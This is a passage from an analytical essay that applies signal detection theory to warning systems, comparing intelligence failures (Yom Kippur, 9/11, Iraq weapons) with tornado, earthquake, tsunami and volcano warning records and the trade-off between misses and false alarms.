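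Analysts had also started out thinking an attack was improbable. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* says the agency's analysts expected Arab military inferiority to prevent an attack, and did not explore whether leaders might risk losing a war to achieve political goals. Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012), in *The Yom Kippur War*, similarly argue that American and Israeli leaders had ruled out total war and so failed to foresee a limited one. Rezk, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, replies that British and American intelligence understood Sadat's intentions very well, and that misjudging Egypt's military capability mattered more.

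Either mistake would have made the exercises better cover. With the illustrative likelihood ratio of 4.5, seeing massed troops raises an estimated 10% chance of war to 33%, but a 1% chance to only 4%.

Israeli military intelligence also had a recent success, and according to the article on Hypothesis, one of its officers reminded the prime minister in October that it had been right in May. But even a long record of correctly giving no warning would mainly have shown how well the analysts understood Egypt's peacetime behaviour, and Egypt was about to exploit that understanding. A staff facing such an enemy should recalculate its likelihood ratios whenever the enemy starts to hold exercises more often, and give more weight to steps that are too expensive to stage repeatedly.

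## What natural hazard warning systems achieve

Unlike the Israeli analysts of 1973, tornado forecasters don't face an adversary who disguises preparations for an attack as exercises. The United States also has about 1,400 tornadoes a year, so a change in forecasters' skill or in their alarm criterion shows up in the statistics within a few seasons. The tornado record is long enough to test whether signal detection theory can distinguish those two changes. The records for earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes are smaller, but they cover both warnings that must go out within seconds and dangers that build up over months.

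### Tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016

A tornado warning from the US National Weather Service tells people in a storm's path to take shelter, usually for about the next half-hour. Forecasters at 122 local offices decide when to issue one. *From Vision to Value* (Graham, 2026) reports that they issued 3,014 in 2025.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, reconstructed the Service's record over 31 years. The official definition of a hit had changed along the way, so they sorted every tornado by when its first warning came:

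| Year | Before the tornado touched down | While it was on the ground | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

When forecasters warned of a tornado in advance, they gave an average of 18.8 minutes' notice from 1986 to 2011, with no trend over time and almost no difference between weak and strong tornadoes. The official average lead time rose steeply for much of that period because forecasters warned of a larger share of tornadoes in advance. The Service counted zero minutes for any tornado without an advance warning, so the official average equalled the share warned in advance multiplied by the average notice. With 18.8 minutes' notice, that gives about 5 minutes for 1986 and 13 for 2011. A reader of the official figure would have wrongly thought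 that warnings were coming earlier.

The false alarm ratio fell slowly over the same years. A lower criterion alone would have raised it, so forecasters must have become better at telling which storms would produce tornadoes. Brooks and Correia place the first gain in d′ in the early 1990s and attribute it mainly to a new network of Doppler radars, which can detect rotation inside a storm. In the late 1990s, hits and false alarms both increased along a single ROC curve, as they would if forecasters had lowered their criterion. d′ rose again in the early 2000s.

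### The break in 2012

In 2012 the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and the lead time all dropped. From 2012 to 2016, the average lead time for tornadoes warned about in advance was 15.6 minutes, about three minutes less than before. The share of tornadoes that were first warned about while already on the ground rose to 12.4%, almost 40% above the earlier trend.

Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before warning but were about as skilled as before. A loss of skill would also have lowered the hit rate, but it would normally have raised the false alarm ratio. On their ROC diagram, the years after 2012 lie on the same d′ curve as the years just before, but closer to the corner that represents never warning. Late warnings are also consistent with this conclusion, because a forecaster who waits for stronger evidence will sometimes get it only once the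 tornado has formed.

They also checked whether the tornadoes themselves had changed. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was similar before and after 2012, and the small differences explain less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate. The later years had fewer big outbreaks. Earlier research had found that forecasters miss fewer tornadoes and issue fewer false alarms on outbreak days, so fewer outbreaks should have meant more false alarms, but the false alarm ratio fell. By comparison, forecasters were under no pressure to cut false alarms for severe thunderstorms, and their record on those warnings hardly changed in 2012.

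After the tornado disasters of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May, forecasters came under pressure to issue fewer false alarms. Intelligence agencies came under the opposite pressure after 9/11, to warn more readily. Brooks and Correia compare their method to archaeology, since it infers what an organisation values from the everyday things it leaves behind. Judged by this method, a formal reform in October 2007, which replaced warnings for whole counties with warnings for the area around a storm, made no visible difference to performance, but an informal change of emphasis four years later altered the national record within months.

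The default length of a warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30 around the same time. A tornado that forms 40 minutes after a warning is issued counts as a hit with a long lead time under the old default, but as a miss under the new one unless the forecaster issues another warning. Shorter warnings therefore explain some of the drop in hits and probably much of the drop in lead time. A stricter criterion is a much more plausible explanation for the fall in the false alarm ratio, because shortening warnings leaves less time for a tornado to form during each one, which would tend to raise the ratio.

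Forecasters missed more tornadoes as they reduced false alarms. In Brooks and Correia's model, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point from its 2008–11 level of about 75% lowers the detection rate by roughly two points. (A sentence in their conclusions mistakenly reverses this relationship.) The extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes, however, and research they cite found that extending lead times beyond 15 minutes does little to reduce deaths further. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, as in the criterion formula, and Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated those harms.

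### The cases nobody counts

All these statements about d′ depend on a false alarm rate, but nobody has counted how often forecasters looked at a threatening storm and correctly decided not to issue a warning.

Harold Brooks proposed a way around this in 2004. He left out easy cases, such as a clear sky, and kept only those in which forecasters have to think about a warning. He assumed that tornadoes make up 10% of these harder cases, so that for each tornado there are nine cases without one. The 10% is arbitrary, but fitting curves to several years of data at a time suggested that the true share was unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

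The following year, a National Weather Service meteorologist objected in print that Brooks had given no rule for telling easy cases from hard ones, and that his answer might depend on the share of each. That share could also change over time, as better radar turned some hard cases into easy ones. Forecasters have two thresholds, one for taking a storm seriously and one for issuing a warning, and a shift in the first could be mistaken for a shift in the second. There is also no settled unit for counting cases. Other researchers had counted one forecast every ten minutes while radar showed storm tops above 40,000 feet, or one per hour for each square on a grid.

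The critic also doubted that new radars alone explained the improvement of the 1990s. Detection had started to rise before they arrived in 1992, and training, volunteer spotters and computer models had all improved. Local offices had also become more persistent in looking for a tornado after warning of one, which is the verification bias found in medical testing, but the critic thought this had played only a minor part.

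Some rough arithmetic shows how much the assumed share matters. Brooks and Correia's yearly figures give average hit rates of 66% for 2008–11 and 51% for 2013–16. Suppose that the false alarm ratio was 75% in the first period and 71% in the second. (The second number is an assumption, equal to the official limit.) The Service then raised about 2.0 false alarms per tornado in the first period and 1.2 in the second, and the rest follows from the share:

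| Assumed share of tornadoes | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion, in standard deviations above the average quiet case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10%, then 7% | 1.67, then 1.53 | 1.26, then 1.51 |
| 10% | 22%, then 14% | 1.18, then 1.11 | 0.77, then 1.09 |
| 20% | 49%, then 31% | 0.42, then 0.51 | 0.02, then 0.50 |

The criterion rises in every row, so the conclusion that it rose holds for any fixed share in this range. The change in d′ is always small, but its direction depends on the share. The size of d′ can hardly be called a measurement, since it varies fourfold in the first period alone. The value of 1.0 for tornado forecasts in the list by Scurich and colleagues is equally suspect.

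The improvement before 2012 also appears at all three shares. If the false alarm ratio had been 75% in both 1986 and 2011, d′ would have risen from 1.10 to 1.75 with a 5% share, from 0.72 to 1.25 with 10%, and from 0.22 to 0.46 with 20%. Brooks (2020), in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, notes more generally that a larger share lowers d′ but doesn't change the qualitative pattern.

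A change in the share of tornadoes among the hard cases would be harder to deal with. If the share was 10% before 2012 and 8% afterwards, d′ rose from 1.18 to 1.25. If it was 12% afterwards, d′ fell to 0.97. Either shift would be too small to notice, yet it would affect the result by more than the difference between 1.18 and 1.11. A loss of skill could explain the whole break, with no change in the criterion, only if the share jumped from 10% to about 15%. That seems unlikely to have happened within a year or so, just when people were calling for fewer false alarms. The evidence is therefore stronger for a stricter criterion than for exactly unchanged skill.

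In 1884 John Finley made 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the United States, and he counted the cases where he forecast no tornado and none occurred. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the complete table: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

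Finley's hit rate was 55% and his false alarm rate 2.6%, which gives a d′ of 2.1. That is far higher than the modern Weather Service's d′, even though Finley had no radar, but it overstates his skill because most of his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado must have been easy. If only nine quiet cases per tornado had been hard, as in Brooks's assumption, and all of Finley's false alarms had come from them, his d′ would be 1.1. Comparing even this lower figure with the Weather Service's is unfair, because picking the right district is much easier than picking the right storm a few minutes ahead.

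### Official targets that conflict

The Service reports three measures to Congress each year and has a target for each: a detection rate of at least 72%, a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) conducted an outside review of its performance for the Commerce Department's inspector general, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. They found that the Service had met the false alarm target in 9 of the 12 years since fiscal year 2011 but had met neither of the other targets in that period.

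One would expect that from a stricter criterion, and Bewley and colleagues mention Brooks and Correia's explanation. The people they interviewed acknowledged the decline, but Bewley and colleagues could not determine its cause, so the 2012 shift remains an inference from the statistics.

The theory suggests that the Service could not have met both targets just by moving its criterion. If 10% of cases are tornadoes, achieving a 72% hit rate with a 71% false alarm ratio requires a d′ of 1.44. At the 1.18 estimated for 2008–11, forecasters who kept the false alarm ratio to 71% would catch 56% of tornadoes. If they caught 72%, about 77% of their warnings would be false. These figures are only illustrative, because the official detection rate is defined differently from the one used here. But managers who set the two targets separately may be asking for more skill than any forecaster has.

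Earlier goals were even more ambitious. Brooks recalls that in the early 2000s the question was whether the Service could reasonably aim for 80% detection with a false alarm ratio of 50%. Under the same assumptions, that would require a d′ of 2.2. Some wanted a ratio no higher than 25%, which would require a d′ of 2.7 at the same detection rate.

The official definitions can also make late warnings look better than they were. Since October 2007, the Service has divided each tornado into one-minute segments. It measures detection as the average share of a tornado's segments that fell under a warning, so a late warning earns partial credit. It also averages lead time over the segments. On 13 December 2022, a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and its warning came seven minutes after it touched down. Its official lead time was still 2.65 minutes.

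Public documents still defined lead time as the time between the warning and the start of the tornado, but reported numbers calculated in the new way. Bewley and colleagues found that this made the average lead time look about 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer than it was. Under the new measure, if a warning comes before touchdown, each extra minute that the tornado lasts also adds 30 seconds to its average lead time, although the forecaster has done nothing more.

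Averages also obscure how the Service performs on the deadliest tornadoes, because 97% of tornadoes fall in the three weakest of the six damage categories. The Service has met its lead-time target since 2008 for tornadoes in the three strongest categories, which cause most of the deaths. The inspector general's evaluators wanted the Service to measure lives and property saved as well. Its parent agency agreed only in part, replying that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and that half of those kill one person. The yearly death toll therefore depends heavily on where a few storms happen to strike.

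Performance also differs widely between local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which carried out the evaluation, calls for further research into why. It compared offices on one measure at a time. Like the Air Force inspectors who looked for cracks, the offices may differ in criterion as well as in skill. Plotting each office's detection rate against its false alarm ratio would help to distinguish the two.

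### A scorecard without false alarms

The Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) compared 338 warnings with 179 tornadoes in Canada in 2023 and 2024. Forecasters had a hit rate of 36%, below the official target of 50%, and a false alarm ratio of 81%. Those rates imply about 64 hits, 115 misses and 274 false alarms.

The project counts a warning as a hit even if it comes up to ten minutes after the tornado starts. Only 26% of tornadoes had a warning beforehand, and 21% had the ten minutes' notice that the government aims to give in 60% of cases. Forecasters caught 56% of tornadoes from supercells, the large rotating storms that produce the most violent tornadoes, but only 17% of those that formed along a line of thunderstorms.

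Even so, the record has improved. The hit rate rose from 23% in 2019–21 to 35% in 2022, and the false alarm ratio was 81% in both of the last two assessments. The gain since 2022 is too small to mean much in a sample of 179 tornadoes.

The Northern Tornadoes Project gave Canada's tornado warnings an overall grade of 60.7 out of 100. Detection makes up 60% of the grade, lead time 30% and tornado watches (earlier, less specific alerts) 10%, and each is scored in proportion to how much of its target the forecasters reached. False alarms don't count, so a service that kept all of Canada under a permanent tornado warning would score extremely well. The project does report the false alarm ratio separately, and it recommends issuing more warnings only if this doesn't raise the ratio significantly.

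### Earthquake alerts

Nobody can issue a useful warning before an earthquake starts. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, detects the first waves near the source and alerts phones further away, where the strong shaking has not yet arrived. People there may get a few seconds to take cover.

Sarah Minson and colleagues at the USGS argued in 2019 that alerts based on forecast shaking would often be wrong even if the system knew the earthquake's exact size and location. Shaking varies widely between places at the same distance from an earthquake, so any forecast for a particular house is only an estimate. Someone who asks for an alert only when the forecast reaches a damaging level should expect frequent misses. Minson and colleagues therefore advised people who can tolerate false alarms to choose a much lower threshold.

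A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the actual shaking at a house follows a bell curve around the forecast on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a doubling. Suppose also that forecasts above any given strength become four times rarer each time that strength doubles. For every 100 occasions when damaging shaking hits the house:

| Alert if the forecast reaches | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
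|---|---|---|---|
| the damaging level | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| half of it | 59 | 41 | 94 |
| a quarter of it | 87 | 13 | 525 |

An alarm that sounds only when the forecast shaking reaches the damaging level misses nearly three-quarters of the dangerous cases. Forecasts of mild shaking are so much more common that the few that turn out far too low account for most of the damage. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the middle of the three thresholds does the least harm overall. If it is 50 times as bad, the lowest one does. The lowest threshold may suit a person who only has to spend ten seconds under a table, while a higher one may suit a factory that has to stop its production line.

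These false alarms involved real earthquakes, but on 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert sent out an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached people through the federal emergency system, the MyShake app and their phones' operating systems. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery for a M5.9* (2026) traces it to five seismometers near the California–Nevada border, whose data the processing centre misinterpreted as an earthquake. Faulty communications between Reno and the data centres caused three to give false readings. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in an urban area, had picked up local noise.

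Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible safeguard only if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the system checks a group of five stations every second and that each fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being present. Five independent faults would coincide about once in 32 million years. If one broken link can disable three of the stations, only three faults need to coincide, which would happen about once in 32 years. With many such groups along the coast, an alert like the one in December would come sooner.

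Waiting for data from more stations would help prevent false alerts, but it would use up the few seconds of warning that make an alert useful. The USGS is changing how its software recognises false triggers while keeping the requirement for extremely fast detection. A single false alert is too little evidence to estimate how often the system gives false alarms.

### Tsunamis and volcanoes

Tsunami centres have minutes or hours to issue a warning. They can quickly estimate the size and position of an undersea earthquake, but they can confirm a dangerous wave only when coastal gauges or deep-ocean sensors record it. That is too late for nearby coasts, so the first warning has to rely on the earthquake alone. US officials have often quoted a count in which about three-quarters of Pacific tsunami warnings since 1948 were false alarms, meaning that no destructive wave arrived. The count dates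 from around 2000, before the network of deep-ocean sensors reached its present size.

That ratio is close to the one for American tornado warnings, but this doesn't mean the two systems have equal skill, because destructive tsunamis are far rarer and a miss can lead to thousands of deaths.

Small earthquakes, swelling ground and changes in gas often precede a volcanic eruption by weeks or months, but they can also fade away without one. In a 2014 paper, Alice Winson and colleagues examined the graded alert levels that observatories had assigned before 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. They judged that the level had accurately reflected the hazard in only about 19% of cases, and in about 30% of the larger eruptions. The other cases were not all complete misses, because an observatory may have raised the alert by one step when it should have raised it by two. Most alert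 levels also describe a volcano's current unrest and don't explicitly forecast an eruption, so they weren't designed to meet the standard used in this test.

### The records side by side

| System | Period and sample | Hit rate | What counts as a hit | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 1884; 2,803 forecasts | 55% | Tornado in a district where Finley forecast one | 72% |
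| US tornado warnings | 2008–11; all recorded tornadoes | 66% | Warning before touchdown | about 75% |
| US tornado warnings | 2013–16; all recorded tornadoes | 51% | Warning before touchdown | lower than in 2008–11 |
| Canadian tornado warnings | 2023–24; 179 tornadoes, 338 warnings | 36% | Warning no later than 10 minutes after the start | 81% |
| ShakeAlert | December 2025; one false alert | no rate | | no rate |
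| Pacific tsunami warnings | 1948 to about 2000 | no rate | | about 75% |
| Volcano alert levels | 1990–2013; 194 eruptions | 19% | Level accurately reflected the hazard before the eruption | no rate |

The closest comparison is between Canadian and American tornado warnings. Canada's 36% hit rate includes warnings issued after touchdown. Without them it is 26%, about half the American rate for 2013–16. Part of the remaining gap may be due to differences in the tornadoes themselves, since brief, weak ones that barely show on radar are hard to warn of anywhere. The American hit rate is also calculated per tornado and the false alarm ratio per warning, and one warning can cover several tornadoes.

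The largest difference between earthquake alerts and tornado warnings is in what counts as a correct alarm. A tornado warning is correct if any tornado forms in the area, however weak, whereas Minson and colleagues count an earthquake alert as correct only if the shaking at the user's own location is strong enough to do damage. By that standard, a tornado warning would be a false alarm for a family if the tornado passed a mile from their house. Of all these records, only Finley's includes the cases where no tornado was forecast and none occurred, so only his gives a false alarm rate without an assumption about those cases.

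## From the 9/11 miss to the Iraq weapons false alarm

American agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thirteen months later they wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. McClelland speculates that agencies move their threshold after a well-publicised mistake, and calls this pair an obvious example. It is the most famous example in intelligence, but it rests on two cases, while the tornado record covers thousands of warnings.

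### The alarms of summer 2001

The agencies raised many alarms before 9/11. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, counts more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden in the president's daily intelligence briefs between 20 January and 10 September 2001. In late June an advisory warned of a high probability of "spectacular" attacks soon. The military put troops in six countries on their highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the American embassy in Yemen closed. Some officials had doubts. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was merely studying American reactions. Counterterrorism officials were especially worried about 4 July, but the day passed quietly, and by the end of July the surge of reports had stopped.

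Most of the reports pointed to targets abroad. On 2 July the FBI told other agencies and local police that it had no credible information about an attack in the United States, though it could not rule one out. Three days later officials from the domestic agencies attended a briefing on the threat and left believing they could not send advisories to their field offices. An item in the president's brief of 6 August, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", was the 36th that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about a possible attack at home. The White House's counterterrorism group did not meet to discuss it.

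In effect, the government had two criteria. A threat against an embassy was enough to close it, while the domestic agencies waited for evidence of a plot inside the country. The alarms about al-Qaeda were arguably a hit under Davis's definition of strategic warning, which concerns a change in the level of a threat, but they were a miss as warnings of an attack on American soil.

A lower criterion at home might not have been enough, because the agencies had also failed to combine their evidence. The CIA had information from early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, held an American visa and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. In June 2001 a CIA analyst who knew about the visa met FBI agents in New York and watched them examine surveillance photographs from a meeting Mihdhar had attended, but did not mention the visa. Mihdhar received a new visa two days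 later and flew to New York on 4 July. The two men were not put on a watchlist until 24 August. The FBI marked its request for the New York office to search for Mihdhar "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. Sharing what the CIA knew would have improved the government's sensitivity, whatever its criterion.

Analysts had also considered the method of attack. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes an August 1999 paper in which aviation security analysts judged a "suicide hijacking operation" unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. A 1995 National Intelligence Estimate had listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable to terrorists. Its 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences, and the intelligence agencies completed no further estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

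Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports. Indicator lists like Grabo's are meant to help with that problem, but the Commission found no evidence that the agencies regularly used such methods against al-Qaeda, except when analyzing the group's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

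### The October 2002 estimate

On 9 September 2002 a senator asked the agencies to produce an estimate of Iraq's weapons within three weeks. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 tonnes, while admitting that they had "little specific information" about it.

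In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the presidential WMD Commission told George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no chemical or biological stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. The agencies were right, however, that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

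*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's report, shows how poor the evidence was. Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Much of the nuclear case rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. Iraq had declared rocket tubes of exactly the same size and material to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story.

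The agencies also combined their conclusions badly. Without the tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department dismissed the tubes but found Iraq's other purchases and activities sufficient. All three therefore endorsed the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Anyone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have rejected it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it accepted the Energy Department's analysis of the tubes and found the rest of the evidence inadequate.

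According to the WMD Commission, analysts had over time reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some took contradictory information as a sign of successful concealment. This was inconsistent if they also counted discoveries as evidence of weapons, because if finding something raises the probability of weapons, finding nothing must lower it. Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors had a 60% chance of finding something if Iraq had weapons and a 5% chance if it had none. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and should lower an 80% belief that Iraq had weapons to 63%. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no sign of a revived programme. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), this had no apparent effect on the agencies' analysis.

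### The beta-shift cycle

Tetlock and Mellers proposed in 2011 that agencies go through a "beta-shift cycle", where beta is again the criterion. Critics blame an agency for a miss, so it lowers its threshold for warning. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To repair that reputation, it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely.

Suppose an agency has a d′ of 1.5 and a false alarm rate of 5%, so it catches 44% of real threats. After a notorious miss, it loosens its criterion until it catches 84%, and its false alarm rate rises to 31%. After a notorious false alarm, it returns to its original criterion. The inquiry into each failure has produced a visible change, but the agency is no better at telling real threats from noise.

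Tetlock and Mellers contrast this with moving to a higher ROC curve. But they call the curves they draw "purely speculative", because nobody knows which curve the agencies are on or how much higher a curve they could reach.

Blame persists because of hindsight and because people judge a decision more by its result than by the quality of the reasoning. Partisans also demand less evidence for claims they like. Agencies can protect themselves from blame for both misses and false alarms without moving their threshold, by hedging their estimates until nobody can show they were wrong.

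### What a pair of errors can show

A miss followed by a false alarm is only weak evidence for the cycle. Suppose an agency never changes its criterion, and each of its notorious failures is equally likely to be a miss or a false alarm, whatever the previous one was. On average, half of all consecutive pairs of failures will then be of opposite kinds. The cycle can explain such a pair in either order, so even if it guaranteed that failures alternate, a single alternating pair would be only twice as likely under the cycle as under a fixed criterion. A stronger test would compare hit rates and false alarm rates before and after the scandal, as Brooks and Correia did for tornado warnings.

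The two errors also came from different people working on different questions. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center and the FBI were responsible for tracking al-Qaeda, while weapons specialists assessed the aluminium tubes. The nuclear judgment began to change before 9/11. The agencies learned about the tubes in March 2001, and the CIA soon concluded that they were probably for centrifuges.

Weapons analysts had already missed a threat in Iraq before 9/11. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a programme much larger and more advanced than they had thought. In 2002, according to the WMD Commission, analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. This earlier miss fits the cycle of misses and false alarms better than 9/11 does, because both errors concerned the same country's nuclear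 programme. But the false alarm came a decade later. As late as December 2000, the agencies reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding the programme.

The 2001 attacks probably still had some influence. The Commission thought the prospect of war, "particularly in the wake of September 11", encouraged analysts to assume the worst and accept dubious information. This is evidence of a looser criterion, but it comes from investigators' impressions of the atmosphere, which they listed among many other causes.

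McClelland's naval parallel is somewhat more convincing, because the USS *Stark* in 1987 and the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 belonged to the same navy and had the same task in the same waters. After the *Stark* was hit, the Navy revised its rules in the Gulf to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first, which is direct evidence of a looser criterion. But both ships also had trouble with their evidence. The *Stark*'s radar failed to detect the two missiles. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner approached, and some of its crew reported that the climbing plane was descending towards them. Better information could have prevented either disaster without any change in the rules.

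### Reasonable beliefs, bad sources and political pressure

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 2010 book that it was reasonable for analysts to infer that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors even though his country suffered greatly for it. It was more plausible that he had something to hide than that he had no banned weapons. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs, which suggests that pressure from Washington did not create them.

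Another political scientist, Richard Betts, had argued since 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Warning more readily would not prevent them all, and leaders who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly. On Iraq, Betts thought the analysts had reached the most sensible conclusion available but should have told policymakers how little direct evidence supported it.

On this view, the false alarm came mainly from a high prior and weak evidence. Analysts who give Iraq an 80% chance of having weapons will be wrong one time in five even if they are perfectly calibrated, so one error does not show that they set their criterion badly. An 80% chance could easily justify sending inspectors back, but the threshold for an invasion is much higher.

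The WMD Commission accepted part of this defence. It did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, but concluded that they should have come much closer to the truth and been more candid about what they did not know. Some of the weaknesses were knowable at the time. For example, the estimate used information from a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator. One insider, however, wrote in a statement excerpted by ProCon that the agencies had been "on solid ground" in how they reached their judgments.

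FPRI gives politics a larger role. Until mid-2002, it argues, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but admitted how little they knew. Then policymakers who wanted public support for confronting Iraq began asking the same questions repeatedly, and the estimates became more alarming and more certain. Earlier assessments had put the chemical stockpile at no more than 100 tonnes. The new upper limit of 500 tonnes was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not on new intelligence. The public version of the estimate also dropped phrases such as "we judge". British assessments hardened in a similar way.

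The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. Analysts universally denied that it had, and the CIA's ombudsman agreed after an inquiry. According to the Commission, some of the missing caveats were lost when officials tried to reconcile the classified estimate with a public paper they had started months earlier.

The analysts' denials are useful evidence, but people do not always notice what influences them, or admit it. One participant told the Commission that the Energy Department "did not want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the department's analysts denied being pressured. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the change in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Pressure in 2002 could explain the estimate's extra certainty, but not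 why the CIA had already misjudged the tubes in 2001.

Comparing estimates of Iraq with those of other countries could help separate these explanations. If 9/11 made analysts more willing to warn about weapons in general, their estimates of countries such as Libya and North Korea should also have become more alarming. If the pressure came from the campaign for war, the change should have been largest for Iraq. The public record contains too few estimates scored for accuracy to settle the matter.

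### Iran, the Detroit plot and Ukraine

McClelland suggests that different offices learned opposite lessons. Terrorism analysts learned from 9/11 that a miss would bring more blame than many false alarms. Weapons analysts learned from Iraq that they could be accused of exaggeration, so they may have become too reluctant to warn. Three later cases allow a rough check of the cycle.

In 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they reported, also with high confidence, that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Critics suspected that analysts were overcorrecting for Iraq or trying to prevent another war. But the agencies had obtained new intelligence, and international inspectors later concluded that Iran's coordinated effort had taken place before the end of 2003, although some work continued afterwards. Caution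 after Iraq may have affected the wording of the 2007 report, but its central judgment held up well, so it is a poor example of a false alarm leading to a miss.

The response to the Christmas Day plot fits the cycle better. On 25 December 2009 a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, but he was not on the no-fly list. Officials then relaxed the standards for adding people, and the list grew from about 4,000 to about 21,000 names by early 2012. The relaxed standards are direct evidence of a looser criterion, though a longer list can also result from better intelligence. This case supports only the first half of the cycle, in which a miss leads to more alarms.

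American officials began to warn their allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to do so. The invasion began six days later. If the Iraq scandal had left American agencies generally afraid of false alarms, they should have been slow to warn. But the evidence was strong, including well over 100,000 troops near the border, so even a strict criterion might have produced this hit.

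French and German officials doubted that Putin would order a full invasion of Ukraine, and some European sceptics cited Iraq as a reason to distrust American claims. The Iraq false alarm may therefore have raised the criterion of the officials who received the warnings more than that of the analysts who issued them. American agencies predicted the invasion correctly but wrongly expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's army quickly.

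### Trying to break the cycle

Tetlock and Mellers, like McClelland, want agencies to score numerical forecasts and use the results to test their methods. They also want to keep the analyst's estimate separate from the politician's view of which error is worse. They cite Ron Suskind's account of Vice President Dick Cheney, who reportedly thought even a 1% chance of missing Iraqi weapons was intolerable. A 1% threshold implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Cheney could have defended that ratio in public without pressing analysts to raise their estimates.

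Politicians may not want the trade-off between misses and false alarms made so clear. Few would admit to tolerating any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, yet ruling out every miss would mean accepting unlimited false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies could offer their overseers a choice of accuracy scores that weight the two errors differently.

Such scores need careful design. Suppose an agency multiplied the Brier score for a forecast by ten whenever the event happened. An analyst who believed the chance of an attack was 20% would get the best expected score by reporting 71%. It would be safer to score probabilities neutrally and apply the agreed costs only to the decision to raise an alarm.

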